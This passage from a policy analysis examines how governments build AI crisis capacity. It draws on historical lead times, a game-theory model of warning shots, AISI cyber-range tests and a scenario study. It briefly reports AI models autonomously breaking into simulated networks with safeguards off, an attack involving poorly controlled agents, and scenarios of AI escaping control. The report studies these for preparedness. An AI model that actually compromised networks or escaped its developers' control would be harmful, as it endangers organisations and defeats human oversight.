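Groups outside the task force have a weaker role than its members. The task force will "reach out" to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Ruberry counts David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, as a member, while Hindustan Times lists him as an external participant along with Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The members form a narrow coalition. Consultation could still change the task force's advice, but the groups it consults cannot block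 a decision.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorisation. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether it would lead to concrete protections or serve as public relations. Trump's own revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 supports Trahan's point, because it shows how easily a president can cancel a predecessor's policy that has no basis in statute.

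An executive body can also be useful while it lasts. Vannevar Bush's research committee of 1940 started without a new law, using the president's discretionary money. Bush could sign contracts within weeks, however, whereas Trump had not said what powers the Super Intelligence Force would have. The Force's most promising assignment is to consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards to the government. Clayton has said that the Force will also look at what Congress might do. If it recommends such a requirement and Congress agrees, Trahan's objection would be much weaker.

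### Weak civilian agencies and strong security agencies

Leicht and Phillips-Robins warned in July that the next alarm would be harder to handle than Mythos. A few weeks' notice may have been enough for software companies to repair their code, but defending against a new pathogen takes far longer because it requires developing vaccines, stocking protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Anyone can download and alter open models, so attackers can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Advanced chips could also run short. If AI becomes essential to the armed forces, the government may regret having allowed so many chips to be exported.

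An unprepared government might respond to such an alarm with sweeping bans, or find that it can do nothing useful. In the first case, Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect control to pass by default to intelligence agencies and the military, which already have money, technical staff and the president's attention. If no civilian office can test an open model and explain which uses are safe, a security official can easily persuade the president that the only choice is to forbid the model. The evaluation might then happen in secret, and companies and citizens would have little chance to challenge it.

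They also fear "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever dangers they happen to hear about. Amazon's role in the June ban is a good example, since the government seems to have acted on what a technology executive told it. A company that saw what happened to Anthropic might not disclose a dangerous ability in its next model.

Their remedy starts with voluntary reviews at the American testing centre, followed by more staff there, tests designed for open models, preparations against pathogens, and eventually legislation. The first step is the weak point because a company can still choose to stay quiet, as they acknowledge when they say that Congress will have to set reporting rules. Reviews before release also miss systems that companies use only internally. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so a check at release would have come too late to stop it.

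Events since July partly support them. The director of national intelligence took charge of AI policy, and the National Security Agency tried to limit a line of private research. But the testing centre's staff moved towards the White House's science and cybersecurity offices rather than an intelligence agency, so the president's own staff has gained the most so far.

Several serious arguments favor giving security agencies the lead. They can handle secret evidence, and some evidence must stay secret because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers exploit it. The National Security Agency employs expert cryptographers, whereas a civilian office with $10 million a year could hardly assess the companies' findings on its own. Private firms may also want to sell to customers their government considers rivals. A country at risk of attack cannot wait several years for a new civilian agency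 to hire and train people.

The opposing case is that once officials treat a subject as a matter of national security, which scholars call securitisation, secrecy and emergency powers seem normal and outsiders find it harder to ask whether a measure works. A March 2025 essay in Leicht's newsletter *Threading the Needle* disputed the common view that AI's move into national security was inevitable and called the idea a self-fulfilling prophecy. Security agencies have little experience of regulating domestic companies, and a secret process makes favouritism hard to detect. Allies also notice such measures, and after the June ban the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau wrote that a nation dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight".

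The cryptography dispute shows that either argument is hard to apply as a general rule. Secrecy about a weakness protects people until someone repairs it. But the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), argued for careful disclosure and against slowing research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries. If she is right, a long pause would mostly delay the people designing replacements. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is a partial answer. It belongs to an intelligence agency but publishes advice for ordinary companies, and it is working with AISI on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

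Buck Shlegeris used the Iraq War to argue that who holds power inside a government may matter as much as which agency has the expertise. Unlike Iraq policy in 2001, AI policy in 2026 swung back and forth within weeks under the same president.

### Private expertise and state control

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) explains why no arrangement with private experts satisfies a government for long. A state that depends on these experts wants them to be as capable as possible, which usually means leaving them alone. But it also wants to stop them from building the wrong things or selling to rivals. That is hard to do without strict control, which slows the experts down.

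Their theory predicts the form of control from the speed of technological change and the strength of rivalry between great powers. The table lists each predicted approach and the period in which they find it in American policy on autonomous weapons.

| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate technological change | The state and companies build expertise together (1990s) | The state builds its own expertise (mid to late 2010s) |
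| Fast technological change | Voluntary guidelines and self-regulation (2000s to mid-2010s) | Binding rules with monitoring and penalties (early 2020s) |

In the 1990s the United States spent about thirteen times as much as China on defence, but by 2015 it spent only 3.7 times as much. The Pentagon responded by trying to build its own AI capacity, and set up a joint AI centre in 2018, but the private sector was better at attracting talent. When AI then advanced quickly, the government bought more from companies and added rules, such as vetting of commercial drones and limits on chip sales to China. Johansen and Kruck argue that these shifts matched the two conditions more closely than they matched elections. The government did the most to build its own capacity under Trump, although his Republican Party usually prefers to leave such work to business.

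The evidence comes from one country and one kind of weapon, and it is debatable when technological change sped up. Johansen and Kruck call change moderate in the mid to late 2010s, partly because patent numbers levelled off. As a sign of faster change in the early 2020s, they cite a finding that the computing power used for training doubled every 3.4 months. But OpenAI had published that rate in 2018, for the largest training runs since 2012. If the figure belongs to the earlier period, the theory would have predicted binding rules several years before they appeared.

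In 2026 both conditions were strong, so the theory predicts binding rules with penalties. The security memorandum of 5 June fits, since it used contracts to stop suppliers from disabling military systems. Civilian policy fits poorly. The government chose voluntary testing, imposed a ban ten days later, lifted it within three weeks and then asked companies to police themselves. Neither China nor the pace of AI research changed enough in ten days to explain the shift. A better explanation is that the administration was divided and no one could have told the president how dangerous the jailbreak was.

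The theory does describe the government's predicament accurately. Officials needed Anthropic's model to find weaknesses in American software, but they feared what others would do with it. A larger testing centre would not remove that conflict, but it would let the government rely less on what companies say about their own and each other's products.

### Why a warning shot might speed up a race

Many people expect a limited AI disaster to frighten governments and companies into slowing down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that this hope is probably mistaken. In the model, two rivals are racing to deploy an extremely powerful AI system. The one who deploys first pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, wins most of a prize V. If the system is unsafe, both rivals suffer the same catastrophe, D. With π as the chance that the system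 is safe and S as the loser's share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second = SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for the catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares going first with going second. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), going first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however bad the catastrophe would be. A warning shot that convinces both sides that D is larger therefore does not change which option is better.

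It becomes worse if each side thinks its own system is safer than the other's. The advantage of going first is then

π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂)

where π₁ is the chance that one's own system is safe and π₂ is the chance one gives the rival's. Now a larger D makes going first more attractive, because it seems more important to keep the careless rival from winning. Suppose I is 10 and a developer gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe. The table shows how large the prize must be before the developer prefers to go first.

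| Believed cost of catastrophe, D | Rival seems equally safe | Rival's system has a 70% chance of being safe |
|---|---|---|
| 50, before the warning shot | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 90, after the warning shot | 12.5 | 1.25 |

Without a rival, the developer would need a prize above 25 to justify the risk before the warning, and above 35 after it. In the race, the warning instead makes a developer who distrusts its rival willing to deploy for a much smaller prize.

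Tan's conclusion depends on what people learn from the accident. In the model, a warning shot teaches them only about the size of the catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack also taught them how well a leading developer controlled its own agents. If a developer lowers its estimate of the chance of keeping control from 80% to 50%, for both its own system and its rival's, the prize it needs to justify racing rises from 12.5 to 20. The accident then slows the race, even though the catastrophe term still cancels out.

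The model also assumes that if one side holds back, the other will deploy. In a RAND study that Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon examine the choice before a race begins and find that both sides can keep to a safe pace if they fear the catastrophe more than they value winning. Tan replies that a race already in progress is different, because each side expects the other to continue. An agreement that each side could verify would weaken that expectation, though Tan warns that a rival that saw it was about to lose might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

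Tan allows that a warning shot could help if it led governments to change the payoffs. Requiring developers to post a bond, forfeited if they deploy without a safety certificate, would raise the cost of going first. Guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize would reduce the reason to hurry. If the loser gets a quarter of the prize, the prize needed to make going first the better choice doubles in the example, from 12.5 to 25. If the prize is split equally, no prize is large enough.

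American officials in 2026 talked much as the model predicts. Clayton, for example, treated speed as a form of protection. The companies' behaviour is harder to interpret. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its newest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the system does what people intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision, so the delay is weak evidence about the effect of warning shots.

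## How early capacity had to exist and how long it lasted

Governments have usually needed much longer than Anthropic's six-week delay to build a new capacity. British radar, one of the quicker successes, took more than four years to go from the first test to a continuous watch. It helped in 1940 because officials had started early enough.

### Five stages

To judge whether a government was quick enough, it helps to measure more than the lead time, starting the clock when an official first notices the danger and stopping it when the new capacity is in wide use. The capacity can matter only if

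recognition + authorisation + staffing + first useful output + wide use < time left before the decisive event

Recognition ends when the responsible officials take up the problem. Authorisation ends when they have money and legal power, and staffing ends when the first team starts work. That team then has to produce something that works, and the government has to get it to everyone who needs it. The table gives approximate figures for British radar.

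| Stage | What ended it | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, from A. P. Rowe's warning in June 1934 | Tizard committee's first meeting, 28 January 1935 | 7 |
| Authorisation | Daventry test, which released the money, 26 February 1935 | 1 |
| Staffing | Scientists at work at Orford Ness, 13 May 1935 | 2½ |
| First useful output | Approval of a full chain after successful trials, August 1937 | 27 |
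| Wide use | Start of the continuous watch, April 1939 | 20 |

The stages add up to about 57½ months. Rowe's warning came 73 months before the Battle of Britain began in July 1940, which left about 15 months to spare. If Rowe had read the files at the end of 1935 and each stage had taken just as long, the chain would have been ready in October 1940, when the battle was almost over.

The last two stages took more than four-fifths of the time, so a quick decision saves less time than it seems to. Overlapping the stages can save more. The air force practised guiding fighters at Biggin Hill before the chain existed, and Operation Warp Speed paid for vaccine factories before the trials had finished. Overlap costs money because some of the early work turns out to be useless.

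Officials in 1934 did not know when war would come. If the decisive event has the same chance h of happening in any year, the chance that a capacity with a lead time of L years is ready first is

(1 − h)ᴸ

If the chance of a crisis is 10% each year, a government that needs 57½ months to prepare has a 60% chance of being ready in time, and one that needs 30 months has a 77% chance. If the yearly chance is 30%, the figures fall to 18% and 41%.

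### Eight cases

The next table applies the same test to eight capacities. The dates for aircraft carriers come from USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014), and the date of Ukraine's drone branch comes from Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026). The count of AI systems comes from AISI itself.

| Capacity | Start | Useful or wide use | Event it had to precede | Margin |
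|---|---|---|---|---|
| British radar | February 1935 | April 1939 | Battle of Britain, July 1940 | 15 months early |
| US naval research laboratory | August 1916 | Opened July 1923 | Armistice, November 1918 | 56 months late |
| US carrier aviation | 1919 | Full doctrine in 1943 | War with Japan, December 1941 | Carriers ready, doctrine over a year late |
| US microwave radar | November 1940 | Spring 1943 | Height of the Atlantic submarine war, spring 1943 | Almost none |
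| US atomic bomb | October 1941 | July 1945 | German surrender, May 1945 | Ten weeks late |
| Improved anthrax vaccine | November 2004 | July 2023 | A second anthrax attack | No such attack came |
| Ukrainian drone forces | July 2022 | Separate branch, February 2024 | No single event | Useful during the war |
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 | Over 30 AI systems studied by December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |

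Whether the atomic bomb was ready in time depends on which event is treated as the deadline. It came too late for the war against Germany, the rival its builders feared, but before Japan surrendered.

The two radar programmes both began before their countries were at war, and both met their deadlines. Congress approved the naval laboratory while the United States was still neutral, but it missed its deadline anyway. These are mostly famous cases, so they cannot show how often governments are late.

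### Rosen's argument

Stephen Peter Rosen, a Harvard political scientist, argues that armed forces usually have to change before a war for the change to help them win it. According to anonymous course notes on his book *Winning the Next War* (1994), Rosen counts an innovation as major only if it changes how a main branch of the armed forces fights or creates a new branch, so a better weapon alone does not qualify.

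In peacetime, the process starts when respected senior officers see that the conditions of war have changed. They work out how the next war could be won, turn that idea into everyday tasks, and open a path to promotion for younger officers who master those tasks. The last step determines how long the process takes, because an officer needs about twenty years to reach high command. Rosen (2002) wrote in *The Future of War and the American Military* that recruiting and training new officers takes decades, as does building new weapons.

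Carrier aviation is the standard example. Admiral William Moffett, a battleship officer, became the first head of the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics. Aviators objected at first, but Moffett had the standing to win arguments with other admirals and protect flying officers' careers. The navy took 24 years to get from its first formal discussion of aviation to a common doctrine for its carriers.

Rosen argues that war speeds this up only if a service is measuring the right thing, because otherwise it can't learn from the quick feedback combat gives. In the First World War, British planners saw the full value of the tank only when they began to count the manpower an attack used up instead of the ground it gained. In the Second World War, American submarines were sinking Japanese merchant ships long before the navy understood the effect on Japan's economy. By the time a service has found the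 right measure and reorganised around it, the war may be nearly over.

The carriers fit this argument well. So does British air defence, which, counted from the network that defended London in 1917, took 23 years, almost as long as the carriers. Radar itself took only about four years, but it was useful because the air force, as Rosen points out, had already worked out how to pass on warnings and direct its fighters.

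Microwave radar is harder to fit into Rosen's theory. Allied aircraft were already hunting submarines, so Rosen could call the radar a technical improvement to an accepted task, but reclassifying quick successes this way would make his theory difficult to refute.

Ukraine is a better test because it changed how its forces were organised as well as what they used. Colonel Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian officer, argues in Small Wars Journal that the limits Rosen described were those of slow industrial-era forces and no longer apply. Small units tried commercial drones, saw the results at once and passed on what worked, and Ukraine created a separate drone branch after two years of full-scale war. Zhuiko's last post was in the forces' communications directorate, so he has some reason to present them favourably. Volunteers had also been flying drones since 2014, so ten years is a fairer figure than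 two, though still far less than 24. Most of Rosen's evidence is from American forces in the first six decades of the twentieth century.

Such changes do not always take a generation. The National Interest's *Cavalry to Computer* estimates that the change from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships took about half a century, while nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and the doctrine for using them arrived over about fifteen years. It suggests that stronger competition between major powers affects the pace.

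Starting early also risks preparing for the wrong war. Magula's *The Innovation Gamble* examines peacetime changes that armed forces paid for, adopted and then had to undo. Rosen's remedy for technological uncertainty is to develop several prototypes and delay mass purchases until more is known. This gets the slow early work done without committing the whole budget to one guess.

### New agencies and old institutions

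*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House comparison of the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, found that responses to crises mostly relied on existing institutions. This is partly because such institutions have completed most of the five stages before a crisis begins.

When the financial crisis began, central banks and finance ministries already had staff and emergency powers. Even the new Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators, succeeded an older forum. Wilkinson and colleagues think the response worked because four conditions held at once: every major economy was suffering, the institutions existed, experts understood how the crisis spread, and a few officials could act quickly. The drawback of this speed was that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

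Most of the work of defending against WannaCry was done before the attack, and only the last stage, getting the patch widely installed, remained. Microsoft had released the patch in March 2017, two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The attack encrypted files at more than a third of the trusts in Britain's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million.

During COVID-19, the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, and governments disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the later Pandemic Agreement still lacks binding commitments on fair access to vaccines.

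One proposed remedy is to draft agreements before anyone is ready to sign them. American officials had drafted a plan to cut back hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before governments agreed to do so in 2016. Having a draft ready shortens the time it takes to authorise an agreement, but governments still need inspectors.

Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three cases for contrast and describe the chapter as "not a comprehensive crisis audit". They also focus more on international rules than on national agencies.

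Roosevelt created the wartime OSRD in a crisis, and it was soon effective. It mainly added authority, money and contracts to physicists, universities and company laboratories that were already there, and the microwave transmitter came from Britain. A new agency can therefore speed up authorisation, but it saves much less time on staffing unless skilled people already work somewhere else. OSRD contradicts the Chatham House finding if "institution" means a legal body, but supports it if the word means a body of trained people with equipment.

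The second reading matters more for dangerous technologies. A president can sign an order in a day, and in June 2026 the American government stopped a commercial AI model that quickly, but it could not have assembled a large staff of independent testers in the same time.

### What lasted after the danger

A capacity that survives a crisis gives a government a head start in the next one. The best-known account of the ratchet effect is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) by the economist Robert Higgs, who argued that governments settle after a crisis above the level that their earlier growth would have reached. One way to measure the effect is

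share kept = (level after the crisis − expected level) / (peak − expected level)

An agency that would have had 200 staff without a crisis, but grew to 1,000 and then settled at 400, kept a quarter of the increase. The baseline has to be the staff expected without the crisis, because government might have grown anyway. Higgs cared less about size than about authority. He argued that court rulings and laws from one emergency make the next use of power easier, that officials and their clients defend new programmes, and that the public gets used to them.

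The Chemical Warfare Service and the secrecy rules for atomic energy fit this account, but many research bodies do not. OSRD closed in 1947, and the National Science Foundation, which Bush had wanted, began three years later with a budget of $225,000. ARPA lost well over half its budget within a few years. BARDA, which develops emergency medicines, stayed small for more than a decade before COVID-19.

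Legal powers seem to last better than budgets. A secrecy law costs almost nothing to keep, while a laboratory or an inspectorate needs money every year, which legislators can cut once they stop worrying. So after a crisis, a government may keep broad powers to restrict a technology but have too few experts to use them well.

Closing an agency does not always destroy its capacity, because its people and equipment may move elsewhere. After OSRD closed, the National Institutes of Health took over many of its medical contracts. Small organizations that survive can also prove valuable years later. The British research department that provided the first radar team in 1935 had begun in the First World War, and BARDA was nearly fourteen years old when the government needed its contracting staff for the pandemic response. The Epidemic Intelligence Service lasted partly because its officers were useful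 every year.

Some capacities last even though their plans are out of date. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios that American emergency planners adopted after 2001 concerned terrorism. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this fixed set kept shaping the official list of needed capabilities long after the threats had changed.

### Two cyber tests in 2026

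AI leaves governments less time than the technologies in these cases did. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to pass it. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom "Zero Energy"* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released five months after Claude Mythos Preview, passed it.

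Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to obtain a stored credential for the research system's main administrator account. AISI gave them no hints and had planted no route. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency had reviewed the design and found no complete route.

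| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI published the results on 1 December. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

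The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), one standard Windows protection was off and the software lacked recent patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results, so it treats the results as a minimum.

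Peter Haigh, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency, warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations unaided. His agency already had the staff, so it was able to publish its advice on the same day as the results.

AI cyber capability had already grown faster than AISI forecast. AISI measures progress by how long a cybersecurity task a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time the task takes human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat that trend too. The table shows how much the length would grow during three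 of the lead times above.

| Lead time | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Building Zero Energy, 5 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| US microwave radar, 30 months | 13 times | 83 times |
| British radar, 49 months | 70 times | About 1,400 times |

Nobody knows whether either rate will hold for four years, so the bottom row is only an illustration. Even the middle row suggests that an agency designed around today's models would face very different ones by the time it was operating. The bombers that Chain Home had to detect got faster between 1935 and 1940, but they did not improve thirteenfold.

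The time before a dangerous ability spreads to open models, whose safeguards users can remove, may be even shorter. AISI found that leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI sees this gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare.

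On that pattern, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra between about January and April 2027. AISI cautions that the gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps. Haigh expects open models to reach GPT-6 Astra's level in 2027. Before then, a government can get existing agencies to repair software and disconnect old systems, but it could hardly set up, staff and equip a new agency.

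### Which capacities governments could improvise

In an August 2026 study, Mengesha and colleagues tried to identify what governments would need to have ready before an AI crisis. They used scenarios of four kinds, 28 in total: AI systems escaping control, a small group using AI to seize power, AI helping with biological attacks, and AI helping with cyber attacks. The study lists 65 government capabilities, each an action paired with a target, such as containing a deployed model.

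Raters first decide whether a capability applies to a scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects. The research team has done all the rating so far, covering only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

By those ratings, governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. Existing institutions could handle part of the response to biological and cyber attacks, but they were much weaker against a loss of control. In some of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable at once. If each had an independent 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 were ready would be

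0.9¹² ≈ 28%

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are too few to establish such a result. Where no government has ever acted, experts can only make informed guesses about what one could improvise, and they might disagree. The study also cites the Chatham House comparison as showing that response networks formed during crises, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues stress the institutions that existed beforehand.

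Coordination ranked near the top under most of the decision rules Mengesha and colleagues tried. It fell sharply when they counted only measures that could change the course of a crisis by themselves, and containing deployed models came first. They recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, and checking which contacts officials already have with AI companies and allied regulators. Both steps need few resources and would speed up authorisation, but the lead institution would still need people who know how to contain a model.
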